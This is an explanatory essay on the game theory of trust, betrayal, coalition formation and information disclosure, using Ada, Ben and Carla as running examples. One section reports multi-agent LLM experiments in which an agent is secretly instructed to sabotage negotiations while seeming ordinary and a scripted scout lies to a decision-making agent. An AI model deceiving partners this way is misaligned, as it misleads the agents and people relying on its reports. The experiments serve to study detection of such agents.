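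A constrained maximizer also cooperates only when the outcome is nearly fair. Esmaeili explains that Gauthier requires this because someone known to accept any deal better than no cooperation would attract offers that leave her almost nothing.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument for constrained maximization treats everyone else as fixed. The argument may show what a single rational person should do on entering a population of simple rule-followers, but it doesn't show that constrained maximization is the rational choice when the others are choosing their dispositions too. Two constrained maximizers also face a circularity when they meet, because each will cooperate only if the other will. At least some programs can overcome this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Peter Danielson wrote a program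 that approximates Gauthier's rule and cooperates with a copy of itself. Another of his programs did equally well against copies of itself and better overall, because it also exploited partners who would cooperate with anyone.

### Why some cheats survive

Gauthier took people's skill at recognizing one another as given. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987), the economist Robert Frank asked what happens when it takes effort to find out who is honest.

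Ada and Carla's payoffs can illustrate his reasoning. Honest people always cooperate and dishonest people always defect. An honest person can check potential partners and be sure of finding another honest one, but checking reduces her payoff by 0.6, which leaves her with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If she doesn't check, and a share h of the population is honest, she expects 2h − (1 − h), or 3h − 1. She does better by checking only if h is below 0.8.

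When fewer than 80% are honest, honest people check and earn 1.4. Dishonest people are left with one another and earn 0, so honesty spreads by imitation or inheritance. When more than 80% are honest, nobody checks. Dishonest people then earn 3h, 1 more than honest people, so dishonesty spreads. The population settles at about 80% honest, with enough people checking that dishonest people earn no more than honest people.

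An entirely honest population can't last in this model, because its members would have no reason to keep checking one another. More members would be honest if checking reduced their payoffs by less. With a reduction of 0.3, the population would settle at 90% honest.

### Believing that one's own plans show

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) model a player whose decision depends on how transparent she thinks she is. She intends to cooperate but is considering defecting. She believes that her partner will cooperate with probability β, but that if she switches to defection, the partner will sense it with probability α before acting and defect too. In repeated games, by contrast, the partner detects a defection only after acting.

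Let cooperation cost the cooperator c and give the partner b. If Carla cooperates, she expects βb − c. If she defects, Ada's chance of cooperating falls to (1 − α)β, so Carla expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good if

βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, or αβb ≥ c.

In Ada and Carla's game, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, so the condition is αβ ≥ 1/3. If Carla is 80% sure that Ada will cooperate, she needs to think there is at least a 42% chance that Ada would see through her. If she thinks Ada's chance of cooperating is below one third, the condition fails even if she is certain that Ada would see through her.

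In the ordinary one-round game, trusting Ada more gave Carla no reason to cooperate. Here it does, because she has Ada's cooperation to lose.

A larger group can make cooperation easier or harder. Suppose each member can put a dollar into a common fund that returns 40 cents to every member. Holding back saves Carla 60 cents. However, she loses 40 cents for each partner who would have contributed but senses her plan and holds back too. For her to contribute, αβ must be at least 0.5 with three partners, but only 0.15 with ten. Capraro and Halpern point out that people contribute more in larger groups in experiments of this kind. But when sellers compete on price, cooperation falls as their number grows. The model can explain this too, because a firm that keeps its price high loses all its sales if even one rival undercuts it.

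Subjects in these experiments are usually anonymous and play through computers, which should make α zero. Capraro and Halpern suggest that α stays above zero because people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs don't apply. The 2016 version of their paper cites research by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. This supports the model as an account of what people believe. It also means that some people may cooperate because of this mistake, and that an experienced liar who has learned how little others can detect would have less reason to cooperate.

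### How well people spot a defector

All three theories require people to reveal something about their intentions, or at least to think they do. *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) reports a test of whether they do. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, then played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two and privately predicted each one's choice. More than half of the players predicted to defect did so, about twice the defection rate in the whole sample.

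In Bayesian terms, a hunch of that quality shifts the odds by a factor of about three. If Ada trusted Carla at 0.8 and then had a conversation that led her to expect Carla to defect, her trust should fall to a little under 0.6. That should make Ada more careful, but it is far from proof that Carla will defect.

In *We Can See Inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three more studies of this kind and pooled them with the other known replications. They confirmed that people predict better than chance after a short meeting, even when the person they are judging has a reason to deceive them.

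Strangers watching from outside do less well. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven showed subjects clips from a television game show that ended in a Prisoner's Dilemma with real money. On average, subjects rated the chance of cooperation only 7 percentage points higher for players who went on to cooperate than for those who went on to defect. Some of their success came from clues that don't require reading anyone's face. For example, they correctly expected more cooperation from players who volunteered a promise.

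People can guess each other's intentions better than chance, but Gauthier's condition requires more than that. Constrained maximizers have to recognize each other at least two or three times as often as cheats fool them, and the ratio must be higher still when constrained maximizers are rare. The experiments also mostly involve ordinary people with a few dollars at stake, so they are weak evidence about someone like James Meehan, who had months to prepare and a career to protect.

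### The fear of betrayal

Ada's trust in Carla includes both her estimate of how trustworthy Carla is and her willingness to act on that estimate. People may be less willing to take a risk on a person than to take the same risk on a coin toss.

Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser studied the decision to trust in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004). A subject could choose a safe option, which paid 10 to her and 10 to another player, or a gamble. If the gamble succeeded, both got 15. If it failed, she got 8 and the other player got 22. In one version, the other player chose the gamble's outcome. In a second, a random draw determined the outcome, but the other player was still paid accordingly. In a third, a random draw determined the outcome and there was no other player.

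Subjects stated the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the chance. The experimenters compared this minimum with the true probability, which in the first version was the share of partners who had chosen to split fairly. Because a subject's answer could not change the true probability, she had no reason to misstate her minimum. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would answer 2/7 (about 0.29).

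| Who or what decides | Average minimum probability |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.54 |
| Chance, with another person paid | 0.32 |
| Chance, with nobody else paid | 0.37 |

The subjects wanted much better odds when a person could cheat them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this *betrayal aversion*. Dislike of risk can't explain it, because the risk was the same in all three versions, nor can envy of the other player's 22, because the second version had that payoff too. If subjects otherwise cared about their average winnings, they acted as though being cheated hurt about as much as losing another 4, on top of the 2 they actually lost.

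This kind of aversion keeps worthwhile coalitions from forming. Suppose Ada is loyal and gets 0 if she stays out. She should join Carla if her trust in Carla is above one third. If being betrayed hurts Ada by an extra 1, she needs trust of at least one half.

In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States required a higher minimum probability of success to take a risk that depended on a person than one that depended on chance. But the result depends on how the experimenter asks the question. In *Betrayal Aversion Versus Principled Trustfulness* (2012), Fetchenhauer and Dunning told subjects the odds and asked them to choose. The subjects took the risk more often when it depended on a person than when it was a lottery with the same odds. One explanation is that refusing to trust someone feels like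 an insult, and this matters more when people face an actual choice than when they name a minimum probability. The fear of betrayal is probably real, but people sometimes trust despite it.

### A few bad apples

Judging a partner is much harder when members can't identify one another. Suppose the members of a very large group meet in random pairs each round, play the Prisoner's Dilemma and never learn whom they met. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that cooperation is still possible if everyone is an ordinary, patient player. Members can agree that anyone who meets a defector will defect from then on, so one betrayal spreads through the group until it hurts the person who started it.

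Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that ordinary members defect almost all the time, however patient they are, if the group may contain some members who always defect and nobody knows exactly how many.

As a simplified example, suppose a group of many thousands contains between 0 and 99 bad apples, with each number equally likely. Bad apples defect in every round, and Carla, an ordinary member, is thinking of doing the same. If she does, the rest of the group will react exactly as if there were one more bad apple. Her loss is the amount by which one more bad apple reduces how often her partners cooperate.

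As the number of members who always defect rises from 0 to 100, cooperation can fall by at most 100 percentage points in total, so each extra defector lowers it by at most one point on average. The drop may be much larger at some point, for example if the group tolerates 40 defectors and collapses at 41. A partner's cooperation is worth 3 to Carla, so always defecting loses her at most 0.03 a round on average, and it saves her 1 every time she would otherwise have cooperated. Following the group's rule is therefore worthwhile only if the rule has her cooperate in no more than about 3% of rounds.

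The group struggles to deter defection because it doesn't know how many bad apples it has. If everyone knew there were exactly 40, the group could set its tolerance at 40, and Carla's defection would be sure to exceed it. Anonymity matters just as much. The Quebec maple syrup cartel has thousands of members, surely including some bad apples, but it can tell who is cheating because it knows whose syrup it is inspecting.

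### AI agents that rate one another

LLM agents can keep explicit records of named partners, and researchers have begun to test how well agents use these records. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of twenty projects. A project went ahead if four of the five voted for the same terms. One agent had secret instructions to prevent any agreement while sounding like an ordinary negotiator. The others were honest, but some held out for better terms, which can look a lot like sabotage.

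After each negotiation, the agents gave one another trust scores between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. They carried only these scores over to the next project. Some agents used their own criteria, and some used a fixed list of measures, such as how often a partner cast the deciding vote against a deal. Others only reported instances of good and bad behavior, and a Bayesian formula turned the counts into a score, giving less weight to older evidence.

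By the fifth project in the main set of games, honest agents rated the saboteur below all their other partners in at least 82% of assessments. The best method differed between the two models studied most closely, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, but the Bayesian formula worked reliably for both. It worked mainly by raising trust in the honest agents to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed close to 0.5, because agents reported much less bad behavior by the saboteur than good behavior by the others.

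This saboteur tried to block agreement in every game, so it could not build up a clean record before betraying the group. Sarker and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries to future work.

Agents given scores showing whom to distrust, but no instructions for using them, had no statistically reliable advantage in reaching agreement over agents without scores. In one set of games, Grok agents agreed 45.5% of the time without scores and up to 68.5% of the time with both scores and instructions. When the researchers kept the instructions but replaced the scores with random numbers or set them all to 0.5, there was no reliable gain over having no scores.

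The researchers also gave agents both the instructions and scores that other agents had formed without the instructions. In the same set of games, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so agents had been leaving useful information unused. In a set with two hard bargainers instead of one, the gains were 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

Many negotiations failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against an honest agent's proposal that all the honest agents could accept. The hard bargainer usually rated the saboteur correctly, but in only 0.8% of these cases it recognized that its own vote would be decisive because the saboteur was certain to refuse. Gemini agents formed more accurate scores but gained less from them because they ignored or overrode their scores in at least 74% of such votes.

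Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover that a source was lying. An agent running on one of the company's Claude models made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, relying on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

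As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. However, these scouts followed a script, and a liar that told the truth until the one decision that mattered would have left no contradiction to find.

An agent can also trust too little. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and each fact favoring the right one was known to only one agent. The group could succeed only if agents spoke up against the apparent consensus and the others believed them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

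Making agents more skeptical would help against the lying scout but make these groups worse, and making them more trusting would have the opposite effect. Anthropic argues that human trust avoids this dilemma by being conditional. For instance, courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Agents that meet as strangers have no comparable institutions and no reputation to lose.

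## Forming a coalition when members' aims are private

Secrecy can hurt a group even if nobody betrays anyone. People who want to work together must first agree on terms, and each has a reason to hide how much the venture is worth to her. As a result, some ventures that would benefit everyone never start.

### Bargaining over a building

Suppose Ada owns a building that Carla wants to buy. Ada's cost, c, is the lowest price she would accept, and Carla's value, v, is the highest price she would pay. Each knows only her own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Whenever v is above c, a sale creates a gain of v − c for the two to share.

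Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a simple way to bargain. Ada and Carla each write down a price without seeing the other's. If Carla's price is higher, she buys the building for the average of the two. Otherwise Ada keeps it.

In equilibrium, Ada asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and Carla offers 2v/3 + 1/12. Carla's offer is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/12 and 3/4. If Ada raises her asking price s slightly, she gains half the increase on every sale that still goes through, but she loses s − c on each sale that now fails. The two effects balance when (3/4 − s)/2 = s − c, which gives s = 2c/3 + 1/4. Carla's rule follows in the same way.

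If Ada's cost is 0.5 and Carla's value is 0.7, Ada asks for 0.58 and Carla offers 0.55, so there is no sale and they miss out on a gain of 0.2. In general, they trade only if Carla's value exceeds Ada's cost by at least 1/4. This rules out about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the ones with the smallest gains. On average the pair still gets 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure does better on average in this example. Their proof covers every procedure, from haggling to sealed bids, because a trusted broker could imitate any of them. Ada and Carla would tell the broker their numbers in confidence, and the broker would make the moves they would have made themselves. If either could gain by lying to the broker, her original moves can't have been her best ones.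 So it is enough to study procedures in which neither side can gain by lying. This is called the *revelation principle*.

One way to make both women honest is to charge Carla exactly Ada's cost, c, and pay Ada exactly Carla's value, v. Neither can then improve her own price by lying, and they trade whenever v is above c. But Ada receives more than Carla pays, so somebody else has to supply the difference, which averages 1/6, as much as the whole gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no fully efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy.

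Without a subsidy, v must exceed c by at least 1/2 on average in the sales that take place. If Ada and Carla traded whenever v was above c, the average gap would be only 1/3, so they have to give up the sales with the smallest gains. Hiring a broker who wants a profit makes things worse, because the broker's most profitable scheme allows a sale only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which halves the possible gain.

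### What the impossibility depends on

Myerson and Satterthwaite's general result is that a seller and a buyer cannot trade efficiently without a subsidy if the seller's possible costs overlap with the buyer's possible values. It assumes that the cost and the value are independent, that every number in each range is possible, and that both people care only about their average gain. Without the second assumption, a fixed price can be enough. Suppose Ada's cost is either 1 or 4 and Carla's value is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. At a price of 2, both agree to trade only when Ada's cost is 1 and Carla's value is 3, which is the one case where a sale is worthwhile. But if every number in between has even a small chance of occurring, efficient trade again requires a subsidy.

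The result also assumes that either person can refuse to take part once she knows her own number. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy, but under them some people who know their own numbers would expect to lose by taking part. If Ada and Carla agreed to such a procedure before they knew their numbers, both could expect to gain. Business partners therefore have good reason to settle the terms of a buyout when they found the firm, before anyone knows who will want to leave.

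Having more people helps too. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many authors have shown that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

### Plans that no subgroup wants to leave

In a group of three or more, a plan can also fail because some members would do better by leaving together. The *core* is the set of divisions of the joint gain that no subgroup could improve on by acting on its own.

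Suppose Ada's building is worth nothing to her, 6 to Ben and 10 to Carla, and everyone knows this. In every core division, Carla gets the building and pays Ada between 6 and 10. If Ada received less than 6, she and Ben could do better without Carla. Ben gets nothing, because Ada and Carla could leave him out and keep any payment he would have received.

If the values are private, a subgroup's decision to leave depends on what its members can tell one another first. *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy* (Wilson, 1978) proposes definitions of the core that differ in how much members can share. In the *coarse core*, a subgroup can base its objection to a plan only on what is already common knowledge among its members. In the *fine core*, members can share as much of their private information as they like. Sharing makes it easier to object, so the fine core contains fewer plans.

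Talking more can therefore make a group less stable. Two farmers who don't know whose crop will fail can both gain by agreeing to share the losses. If they find out first, the farmer whose crop is safe has no reason to sign. Wilson concluded that restricting communication preserves opportunities for insurance. He also gave a three-person example in which the fine core is empty, so every possible agreement gives some subgroup a reason to object.

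Wilson assumed that everyone could verify the information by the time the group carried out its agreement. *Incomplete information, incentive compatibility, and the core* (Vohra, 1999) dropped this assumption, so a plan also has to give members a reason to report honestly. With this requirement, even the fine core of a two-person group can be empty, because a fine-core plan has to be efficient in every case, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this may be impossible. The coarse core of a two-person group is not empty under standard conditions, but the coarse core of a three-person group can be empty.

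Forges, Mertens and Vohra (2001), in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects*, found that the core is almost never empty if members agree before they learn their private information and can pay one another. This result assumes that the value members place on money doesn't depend on how rich they are.

### An offer that gives away a secret

*Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core* (Dutta and Vohra, 2003) argues that the coarse core allows too little communication, because it ignores what members can work out from an offer, and that the fine core allows too much, because it lets members rely on claims they have no reason to believe. The paper proposes a *credible core*, in which a subgroup can use a member's claim about her type only if she would gain from the breakaway plan when the claim is true but not when it is false.

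In one of their examples, Ada owns a building that is worth nothing to her. Carla values it at 10 or 5 and Ben values it at 6 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The three are considering a plan with these payoffs.

| Carla's value | Ben's value | Who gets the building | Ada's payoff | Ben's payoff | Carla's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Carla | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | Carla | 5 | 0 | 5 |
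| 5 | 6 | Ben | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | Carla | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, Carla pays Ben 1 even though he contributes nothing. If Carla's value is 10, she expects 4.5 from the plan. She could instead offer Ada 5.1 to sell directly to her, which would leave Carla 4.9.

Ada doesn't know Carla's value, so she expects an average of 5.25 from the plan, and Carla's offer of 5.1 looks too low. But Carla would lose money by paying 5.1 if her value were only 5, so the offer proves that her value is 10. In that case the plan gives Ada only 5, so she should accept the offer. The plan is in the coarse core, which doesn't allow for this inference, but not in the credible core.

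Other offers give the recipient no evidence that the proposer is telling the truth. In a second example, adapted here to Ada and Carla, a plan will give Carla either 0 or 2, and she can't tell which. Ada says she knows it will be 0 and urges Carla to leave with her, which would give Carla slightly less than 1. But Ada would gain from Carla's leaving in either case, so Carla has no reason to believe her. If the plan would have given Carla 2, she loses more than half of that by leaving.

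Four secretly offered Three a pact to remove Five together, but this offer fails the same test. Four gains from Three's help whether or not it intends to keep its promise to spare Three, so Three cannot tell from the offer which kind of member Four is.

### Learning about partners by working with them

Members who form coalitions repeatedly can also learn about one another from the results. Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier developed a method for software agents to do this. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), each agent keeps a probability distribution over its potential partners' abilities and the effects of actions a coalition might take. After each joint project, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also worked out a version of the core for agents with such beliefs.

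An agent has to weigh what it would earn from a project against what it would learn. Suppose Ada can work with Ben, who reliably earns her 1 a round, or with Carla, who earns her 2 a round if Carla is skilled and 0 if not. Ada thinks there is a 30% chance that Carla is skilled, so she expects only 0.6 from their first round together. If Ada looked no further ahead, she would always choose Ben and never find out whether Carla is skilled.

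With a discount factor of 0.9, always working with Ben is worth 10 to Ada. If she tries Carla once, there is a 30% chance that Carla is skilled and the partnership is worth 20. There is a 70% chance that Ada earns nothing that round and then returns to Ben, for a total worth of 9. The average is 12.3, so Ada should try Carla. She should do so whenever the chance that Carla is skilled is above 1 in 11.

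This works well for abilities, because an unskilled partner can't do skilled work, but less well for loyalty, because a partner who plans to betray the others can act loyally until a better moment comes.

### Why silence can give a member away

Carla may be able to save Ada the trouble by proving something about herself. Suppose she wants to join Ada and Ben's next venture by contributing a plot of land. The land is equally likely to be worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and her partners will offer better terms the more they think it is worth. Carla has an appraisal that she can show or hide but can't forge.

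If Carla never showed the appraisal, her partners would assume the land was worth the average, 60. But then she would do better to show an appraisal of 80 or 100. Once her partners realize this, they take silence to mean 20, 40 or 60, which average 40, so Carla would show a 60 too. Silence then means 20 or 40, so she would also show a 40. That leaves only 20, and Carla might as well show that too.

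Economists call it *unraveling* when people who can withhold facts but can't lie end up disclosing them, because others assume the worst about whatever is left out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. A seller who truthfully states that a box holds "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters.

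Partners who reason this way need only a rule that stops members from lying, not one that forces them to disclose. Maurice Shaughnessy similarly took an evasive answer to mean that his law partner was leaving.

### When silence stays ambiguous

Unraveling requires proof, and Carla can't prove her intentions. Grossman makes a similar distinction between a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, and a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. He suggests that a seller who can't prove quality can still guarantee against something the buyer can observe later, such as a breakdown. Buyers then become suspicious of anyone who offers less than a full warranty.

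Carla could do much the same by posting a bond that she forfeits if she steals from the joint account. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, any bond above 1 removes her reason to defect. If she is loyal, she expects to lose nothing by posting it, so a refusal gives Ada reason to doubt her. But the bond covers only betrayals that Ada can prove, which would include an emptied account but perhaps not a double payment hidden in a roofing bill.

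Disclosure may also be costly. Suppose the land can be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and having it appraised costs Carla 10. If her partners assume it is worth 10 when she says nothing, she gains by paying for an appraisal only if the land is worth more than 20. The values she keeps to herself then range from 0 to 20 and average 10, so her partners' assumption is correct and unraveling stops at 20. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) find a similar pattern in a model of company managers, who disclose only sufficiently good news.

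A third difficulty is that Carla's partners may not know whether she has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye used this problem to explain why managers keep quiet about information whose release wouldn't hurt the firm's earnings. Suppose appraisals are free again, but Carla may not have received one, and if she hasn't, she can't prove it. She can then hide a bad appraisal by pretending she never got it. The following table shows how much she can hide.

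| Chance that Carla has an appraisal | Highest value that she keeps to herself |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

If Carla's partners think there is a 50% chance that she has an appraisal, they take her silence to mean that the land is worth 41 on average, so she hides any appraisal lower than that. The more certain they are that she has one, the less she can hide. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms also withhold less when investors are more likely to find out whether the firm has received information. So it may help Ada to learn that Carla met an appraiser, even if Ada never learns what the appraiser said.

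Carla could also order several appraisals and show only the best. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies someone who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many tests she can run, and she would be tempted to pick among the results, she does worse than if she could commit to running only the public one. Ada, for her part, may have time to read only a few documents. Milgrom shows that a salesman will then present his most favorable facts, and the buyer will assume that the rest are no better than the least favorable fact presented.

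### Disclosure that invites exploitation

In the unraveling argument, Carla wants her partners to know the truth whenever it is better than they assume, but she may not want Ada to know it when they are bargaining over a price. If Ada can make a final offer and learns that the building is worth 0.7 to Carla, Ada can charge almost 0.7 and keep nearly all the gain. The same is true at any other value, so Carla has no reason to disclose hers.

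*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers bargaining of this kind, in which one side would give the other only the minimum it would accept if it knew the other's type. Being able to disclose evidence can leave a person worse off than having none to show, but only in some equilibria.

A disclosure can also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries, North and South, in a dispute over territory. North offers South a share, and if South refuses, they fight for all of it. Only South knows whether its army is strong.

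Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 1 and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. South would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so fighting is worth 0.6 to a strong South and 0.2 to a weak one. North thinks there is a 25% chance that South is strong. North could offer 0.6, which either type would accept, or 0.2, which only a weak South would accept. The low offer is worth 0.65 to North on average, compared with 0.4 for the high one. North therefore offers 0.2, and if South is strong, the two fight a war that both would rather avoid.

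South could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also find a weak point in its defenses. North could then raid that point, in which case North would gain 0.1 and South would lose 0.15. Without an inspection, North doesn't raid, because it would have to guess between two locations and would lose too much if it guessed wrong.

| If South is strong | North's payoff | South's payoff |
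|---|---|---|
| No inspection, then war | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unconditional inspection, then a deal and a raid | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Inspection only after North commits to a deal without a raid | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A strong South would rather fight than submit to an unconditional inspection, but it would accept an inspection if North first bound itself to offer 0.65 and not to raid.

### Disclosing only if the other side commits

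In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a binding rule, called a *commitment device*, that can depend on the other side's rule. The device determines both what its owner does and whether its owner reveals its type. Suppose the agreed terms are no raid and a share for South of 0.65 if it is strong or 0.2 if it is weak. The procedure then works as follows.

1. South learns its own type, and each country submits a device.
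2. Each device checks whether the other is the agreed one.
3. If both are, South reveals its type, and North makes the agreed offer for that type and doesn't raid.
4. If North submitted a different device, South reveals nothing and goes to war. If South did, North offers it nothing.

Neither country gains by submitting a different device. North expects about 0.69 from the agreement but only 0.5 from war. A strong South gets 0.65 from the agreement and would get 0.6 by fighting, while a weak South would get 0.2 either way. A weak South would like to pass for a strong one, but the inspection prevents this.

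DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, in general, such devices can sustain any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every type of every player at least as much as the other players could hold it to. Françoise Forges had earlier proved a theorem for binding devices without verified disclosure, in which an agreement also had to give players a reason to report honestly. The agreement between North and South does not meet this requirement.

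Ada and Carla could use the same method to avoid the bargaining loss. Each would commit to trade at the price halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, and to reveal her number only to someone who had made the same commitment. With a cost of 0.5 and a value of 0.7, they would now trade at 0.6. Averaged over all possible costs and values, their combined gain would be the full 1/6.

Conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. In an earlier version of the work, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton note that ordinary unraveling would be enough if South had no weak point, or could prove its strength without exposing it. A strong South would show its strength, so North would know that a silent South was weak. Separating the two facts, so that South can reveal only its strength, may be easier than building a commitment device.

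The theorem makes strong assumptions. Each player must be able to prove its type, read the other's device and trust that this device governs the other's behavior. The players also need a shared source of randomness for some outcomes, and they must agree in advance on what they are aiming for. The theorem doesn't determine whether South should get 0.65 or 0.68. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires.

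They expect computer programs to come closest, because one program can base its decision on another's code. But the code may contain information that its owner wants to keep private until the other side commits. One remedy they suggest is to put copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where the copies can read each other but can report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes everything inside it.

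Cryptography may offer another solution. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows how someone can commit to a hidden set of rules, prove that the rules have certain properties without revealing anything else about them, and later prove that she followed them. North could then prove to South that its rules forbid a raid without revealing the rest. However, *Conditional Recall* (2025) warns that commitments based on reading code have problems if the other side can't inspect all of the code, or if its owner can change it afterwards.

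## Secret side deals inside a coalition

Even after a group has agreed on terms, two of its members may do better by breaking away together. One may have to pay the other to take part, as when Carla promised Ben a third of the money. *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) found that a patient group can deter almost any breakaway if everyone can see who paid whom, but often can't if the payments are secret. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) revises and extends these results.

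### Agreements that hold for one round

A division is in the core if no subgroup could earn more on its own. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla earn 12 together, any two could earn 7 without the third, and one alone would earn nothing. If Ada gets 6, Ben 4 and Carla 2, the division is not in the core, because Ben and Carla have 6 between them and could earn 7. An equal division is in the core, because each person gets 4 and every pair therefore has 8.

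If any two of the three members could earn 9 on their own, no division of the 12 would be in the core. Each pair would need at least 9, so the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 27. But each member belongs to two pairs, so those totals always add up to twice 12, or 24.

### Punishing one member is enough

A group that meets repeatedly can hold together even when the core is empty. Ali and Liu show this with three people, here called Ada, Ben and Carla, and a room for two. The monthly payoffs are as follows.

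| | With Ada | With Ben | With Carla | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Ben** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carla** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

In a single month, no arrangement is stable. If Ada and Ben share the room, Ben and Carla would both rather share it with each other. If Ben and Carla share it, Carla and Ada would both rather share it with each other, and if Carla and Ada share it, Ada and Ben would.

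Now suppose they choose roommates every month. Their rule is that Ada and Ben share the room, but if Ben ever moves in with Carla, Ada and Carla share it from the next month on and Ben lives alone. By leaving Ada, Ben gains 1 this month and loses 1 in every later month. The later losses have a present value of δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so he stays if δ is at least 1/2.

Carla would gladly break the rule, because she would get 2 instead of 1 this month and 3 a month afterwards. Her willingness doesn't matter, because she can't move in with Ben unless he agrees.

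The group must also be willing to carry out the punishment. While Ada and Carla share the room, Ada would prefer to live with Ben, and he would like to move back in. If Ada and Ben do this, Ben and Carla share the room from the next month and Ada lives alone. The same calculation that deterred Ben now deters Ada. A similar threat deters Carla when she is living with Ben.

Ali and Liu call a rule of this kind a *convention*. It prescribes what the group does next after every possible history. A convention is *stable* if, after any history, no individual or subgroup can make all its members better off by departing from it once, when everyone expects the group to follow it afterwards. In the 2026 version, a stable convention is called a perfect coalitional equilibrium.

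It has been proved that if everyone can observe everything and no two members have exactly the same interests, a sufficiently patient group can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each member more than it could secure alone. The folk theorem for players who can only deviate one at a time gives the same range, so allowing patient members to break away in groups doesn't narrow it.

A subgroup acts only if all its members agree, so the convention has to deter just one of them. Every possible breakaway group has one designated scapegoat, who is treated as the only offender. The others go unpunished and may even gain, as Carla would have.

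The grim trigger that kept Ada and Carla cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not stable in this sense. It deters each from cheating alone, but once it requires both to defect forever, they would both gain by agreeing to cooperate again. According to Ali and Liu, every punishment that is the same for both players fails in this game.

One punishment that works is to make the cheat compensate the victim. If Carla cheats, she must then cooperate for one round while Ada defects, which gives Carla −1 and Ada 3. Afterwards both go back to cooperating. Ada has no reason to let Carla off, and Carla accepts the bad round because she wants to get back to 2 a round. With these payoffs the scheme works if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

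Members with exactly the same interests are an exception, because nobody can punish one of them without punishing the rest. Suppose two players both get 1 if they choose the best option together and 0 otherwise. No convention can hold them below 1, because whenever it called for a worse option, both would gain by switching. Two copies of an AI system with the same goal might be such a pair. But if the players' interests differ even slightly and they are patient, a convention can split them.

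### Payments that everyone can see

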